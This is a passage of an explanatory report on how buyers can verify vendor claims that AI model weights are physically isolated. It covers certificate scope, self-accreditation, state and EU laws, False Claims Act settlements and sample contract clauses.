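| ISO 27001 certificate | The vendor | Whether the vendor manages network risks the way it decided to | Three years, with yearly check-ups | The certificate, yes; the audit report, rarely |
| FedRAMP authorisation | The cloud provider draws the boundary and the government has to accept it | NIST's controls, including an attempted break-in | As long as the provider passes monitoring and yearly assessments | Only the public listing |
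| Defense Department authorisation | As for FedRAMP | The same, plus the department's requirements for the Impact Level | Whatever the authorisation specifies, with continuous monitoring | Generally not |
| IEC 62443 certificate | The supplier | What a product or system is capable of | The certified version | The certificate, yes; the report, if the supplier shares it |

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. The criteria require protection at the system's boundary but let the vendor choose the measures. If one vendor writes that a firewall separates its servers from its offices, the auditor checks the firewall's settings and perhaps a sample of rule changes. If another writes that no cable joins the storage room to any other network, the auditor has to find a way to check that. Both vendors can get a clean opinion, so the buyer needs to read the description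 of the controls as well as the opinion.

The vendor can also leave its cloud provider out of the audit, which accountants call the carve-out method. The report then lists the controls that the vendor assumes the provider has. Reports also go out of date. One that covers the year to 31 December might reach the buyer in March, and vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", signed by their management rather than the auditor, stating that nothing important has changed.

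An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages security. The standard's list of 93 possible controls includes segregating groups of users and systems on a network, and VLANs can satisfy that requirement. A company may exclude a control if it gives a reason in its statement of applicability, a document buyers should ask for.

Government authorisations rest on stricter testing, but each covers only one service. A vendor doesn't become authorised by renting servers in an authorised cloud, and the commercial edition of an authorised service may run on different machines. An Impact Level 6 authorisation is good evidence of physical separation from unclassified systems, but only for the copies of the weights inside the authorised cloud.

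IEC 62443 certificates mostly cover products, systems and how suppliers develop them. They show the security level a product can support, but not how a site has installed it. Certificates for a whole operating site are newer and much rarer.

### A valid certificate that leaves out the weights

Suppose a vendor has an ISO 27001 certificate that covers "development and support of the hosted assistant" at its Dublin office. A subsidiary trains the model and keeps the weights in a rented data centre in another country. The inference servers are in a public cloud.

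A valid ISO 27001 certificate may not cover the systems that store model weights. For example, auditors might visit a vendor's Dublin office and find that the guest Wi-Fi is separate from the staff network, that departing employees lose their accounts on time, and that the company reviews its cloud provider once a year. They would be right to renew the certificate. The vendor might then advertise "ISO 27001-certified, isolated infrastructure" in its brochure, even though the auditors never examined the weight store and the subsidiary that runs it is outside the certificate's scope.

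To check whether a certificate covers the weight store, a buyer can ask which company operates the store and at what address. If the certificate doesn't list that company and address, it is no evidence about the store. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* similarly advises auditors to obtain the SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that their scope covers the model provider's training environments. A buyer should also check that the scope covers archives, backups and inference servers.

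A certificate with the wrong scope still shows that the vendor can keep records and submit to an outside check, which many small vendors can't do.

### When a company accredits itself

Some facilities have no outside assessor. The draft SL5 standard applies the rules for US intelligence facilities but lets a developer's own security officer accredit them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

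Having the company's own officer certify the site is practical for several reasons. Government accreditors work on facilities for classified information, so a developer without a classified contract may have no agency to ask. Waiting for an inspector could also use up much of the six months that the task force allows for a switch to SL5. The officer already knows the site well, and every outsider who studies its defences is one more person who could reveal them. The required signature also makes a named person responsible.

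The officer who accredits the site works for the company that wants it open. If a new data centre has cost billions of dollars, refusing to accredit it over a gap in a wall would take unusual independence. The company also controls most of the other decisions. The draft applies only some of the intelligence rules, depending on which threats the company prioritises, and it replaces government clearances with the company's own vetting scheme.

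One US agency can normally accept another's accreditation of a facility without inspecting it again because both follow the same rules, but a buyer has no such reason to accept a company's accreditation of itself.

Self-accreditation is probably better than nothing, since it forces someone to compare the building with a written standard. A buyer should still give self-accreditation about the same weight as any other statement by the vendor until an outsider has read the accreditation file. A former government accreditor, paid whatever the outcome, would help a great deal by inspecting the site and countersigning. The buyer could then ask for the rules the company chose, the exceptions it granted, and the date of the outsider's visit, all from the file.

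### What the law requires of developers

Four sets of rules now cover weight security at the largest developers.

| Law | Dates | Duty on weights | Outside check | What a buyer can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Applies from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | Security reviews "as appropriate" | Summaries, where necessary |
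| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that describes weight security | None required | The framework, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | None required so far | Similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audit | The framework, an audit summary and a redacted audit report |

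#### The European Union

The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models one way to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive evidence that they do.

A company that signs the Code has to name the kinds of attacker its security should stop, then choose measures to match. The Code's security appendix, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists some measures directly relevant to isolation. One is to keep a register of every device and location where the company stores unreleased weights, which it could use to answer the question about forgotten copies. Others are to limit the output of software that can reach the weights and to inspect sites for unauthorised devices. The appendix doesn't require an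 air gap or separate switches, and the only network separation it specifically lists is between the guest and work networks. A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The provision on outside reviews is also loose. It calls for independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a large developer will rarely conclude that its own expertise falls short. Nor does a signatory have to apply any of these security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so more closed models drop out of the commitment as open models improve.

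The EU's AI Office receives a report on each model that describes all the security measures and how far they align with guidance such as RAND's. The report is unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Buyers get only a summary, and only "as necessary", but a large customer could ask the vendor for the full report's security pages in confidence.

#### California and New York

California's law is mainly about disclosure, and the legislature's findings state an intent to create more transparency (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must address how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It must also address the use of third parties to assess risks, though the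 law doesn't require the developer to hire any. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers can redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. For a buyer, the main difference may come from rules that the state's Department of Financial Services writes later. The department has broad powers to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and it has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade. It could require more detail about weight storage than either state's statute does.

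#### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as a significant step beyond the other two because it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The House passed the Senate's version 110 to 0 without amendment (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so a buyer who signs a contract today won't have an audit report to read for well over a year.

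The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has sensible rules on auditor independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

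The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework. The Act sets no minimum for weight security. If the framework promises only to "segment environments of different sensitivity", a developer with VLANs on one switch can pass. A buyer should therefore read the framework before the audit report, to see whether it makes any promise about isolation that an auditor could find broken.

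Three other details limit what buyers can expect:

- **Coverage.** The framework and audit duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small vendor hosting someone else's model is outside them.
- **"Unreleased" weights.** The Act doesn't define the word. It most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published, but a vendor might argue that a model on sale to the public has been released.
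- **Theft.** Copying the weights counts in itself as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A developer could lose its best model and owe no report under that heading.

The developer will probably redact the pages about weight storage most heavily, since cybersecurity is one of the permitted reasons for redaction. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask to read the relevant pages.

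### What a false isolation claim can cost

Under the Illinois act, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, unless it spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, but customers keep any rights they have under other laws.

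Federal contractors face larger sums under the False Claims Act, which covers companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. A court can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower who brings the case can receive up to 30% of the proceeds. Companies have settled several such cases about cybersecurity:

- In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $9 million over allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million.
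- In March 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had given itself a security score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct it.
- In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security flaws and misstated how well its software met security standards. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in.

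The Illumina position matters for isolation because an undisclosed cable may never lead to a theft. The MORSECORP case shows that self-assessments can be unreliable, and that a company may stay silent after an outside assessor reports poor results.

The nearest case in consumer law involved "end-to-end" encryption, another technical term with a strict meaning. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Zoom had advertised it for video calls while keeping keys that could decrypt the calls. Zoom settled in 2020 without a fine but accepted a long-lasting order that included regular outside assessments. It later agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action over several privacy and security complaints, including the encryption claim.

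None of these settlements was about an air gap, and companies usually settle without admitting liability. The claims involved could also be compared with a standard, a contract or an accepted definition, but a vendor accused of lying about an "air gap" could point to IBM's page on logical and cloud air gaps and argue that it had used the term as the industry does. A private buyer could avoid arguing over the term's meaning in court by settling it before signing.

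### Five contract clauses

Under many standard contracts, the written agreement replaces all earlier statements, so "air-gapped" in a brochure or sales slide may give the buyer no claim for breach of contract. Copying a general security recommendation into the contract doesn't help much. RAND, for instance, advises operators to "isolate weight storage to prevent external access and interaction". That is reasonable advice, but as a contract term it would not settle what counts as external or whether a firewall is enough.

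The clauses below are for the four-server company described earlier, which is buying a rack with one slow outbound line. They are in plain language, and a lawyer would need to adapt them to the contract and local law.

#### The boundary

> The weight zone is the equipment listed in Schedule 1, in the room shown on the attached drawing. It contains every copy of the model's weights that the supplier holds for this customer, including backups. No device or cable connects the weight zone to anything outside it, except as Schedule 2 allows. "Device" includes switches, management controllers, power equipment and radios.

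This stops the supplier from choosing a convenient meaning of "isolated" after a dispute begins. The sentence about copies covers forgotten backups, and the last sentence covers devices such as power strips, which people may overlook because they don't think of them as computers. The clause avoids the term "air gap". If the supplier insists on using it, the contract should define it by reference to this clause.

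#### Permitted connections

> Schedule 2 lists every connection across the boundary, with its two endpoints, the traffic it may carry and its maximum speed. Any other connection breaches this contract, even if nobody has used it. The total data leaving by all routes, including hand-carried drives, may not exceed 5 gigabytes in any 30-day period.

For this company, Schedule 2 lists one connection, which runs from the gateway to one office server and carries only questions and answers, at 1,920 bytes per second. At full speed, that comes to just under 5 gigabytes in 30 days. Without the total, a supplier could add three more slow connections and defend each one as harmless. The words "even if nobody has used it" mean the buyer doesn't have to prove that data crossed.

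A busy hosted service couldn't run within such a low total. Its vendor could instead promise that copying the whole model would take at least a stated time, and say how much compression it assumed.

#### Notice of change

> The supplier tells the customer 30 days before it changes anything in Schedules 1 or 2, moves a copy of the weights, or gives another company administrator rights. In an emergency it may act first and tell the customer within 24 hours. An emergency connection ends after seven days unless the customer agrees in writing to keep it. The supplier reports any unauthorised copying of the weights within 72 hours of discovering it, even if no one has been harmed.

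Most drift happens through small repairs, so this clause sets an end date for the temporary cable. It also covers weight theft that Illinois law does not require a developer to disclose. The clause refers to the schedules so that the supplier doesn't have to send a notice for every software patch, because a customer that receives 200 notices a year will stop reading them.

#### Inspection and tests

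> An assessor chosen by the customer may inspect the weight zone and run the tests in Schedule 3 every six months, after any change to Schedule 2, and once a year at two days' notice. The supplier authorises the tests and supplies the access they need. A certificate doesn't replace these tests. The supplier obtains the same rights from any company that hosts its equipment, or names the companies that have refused.

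Schedule 3 can reuse the tests from the acceptance test described earlier. Written authorisation protects the assessor legally. Giving only two days' notice of the visit makes it harder to tidy up beforehand, though the visit won't catch a cable that someone can unplug in a minute. The last sentence is for a buyer who is two contracts away from the physical network. It may produce only a list of refusals, but that list would still show the buyer how far its evidence extends.

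Vendors can fairly object to letting every customer's assessor into the server hall, since each visit carries risk. One assessor could work for all the customers and share the findings with them in confidence. The Illinois rules on financial interests and fees would be a good model for appointing that assessor.

#### The remedy

> If a test finds a connection that Schedule 2 doesn't list, the supplier removes it within 24 hours, pays for a new test and refunds 30% of the fees since the system last passed a test. If this happens twice in a year, or if the supplier knew of the connection, the customer may end the contract and recover all prepaid fees. The supplier's general limit on liability doesn't apply to these payments.

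Without an agreed sum in the contract, ordinary damages for a stray cable that nobody used would be very small, because the cable caused no loss that a court could measure. The percentage has to be a defensible estimate of what the missing protection was worth, because courts may refuse to enforce a figure that looks like a punishment.

Counting the refund from the last clean test also gives the supplier a reason to look for problems itself. Suppose the fee is $50,000 a month, the system passed on 1 March, and an assessor finds a stray cable on 1 June. The refund is $45,000, but it would be $15,000 if the system had also passed a test on 1 May.

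A refund can't recover stolen weights, so if the weights belong to the buyer, the remedy is mainly useful as an incentive for the supplier to prevent theft. A small customer of a large hosted service probably won't get all five clauses. It should ask first for the definition and the list of connections, because an honest vendor can easily provide them and they make any later lie a breach of contract.
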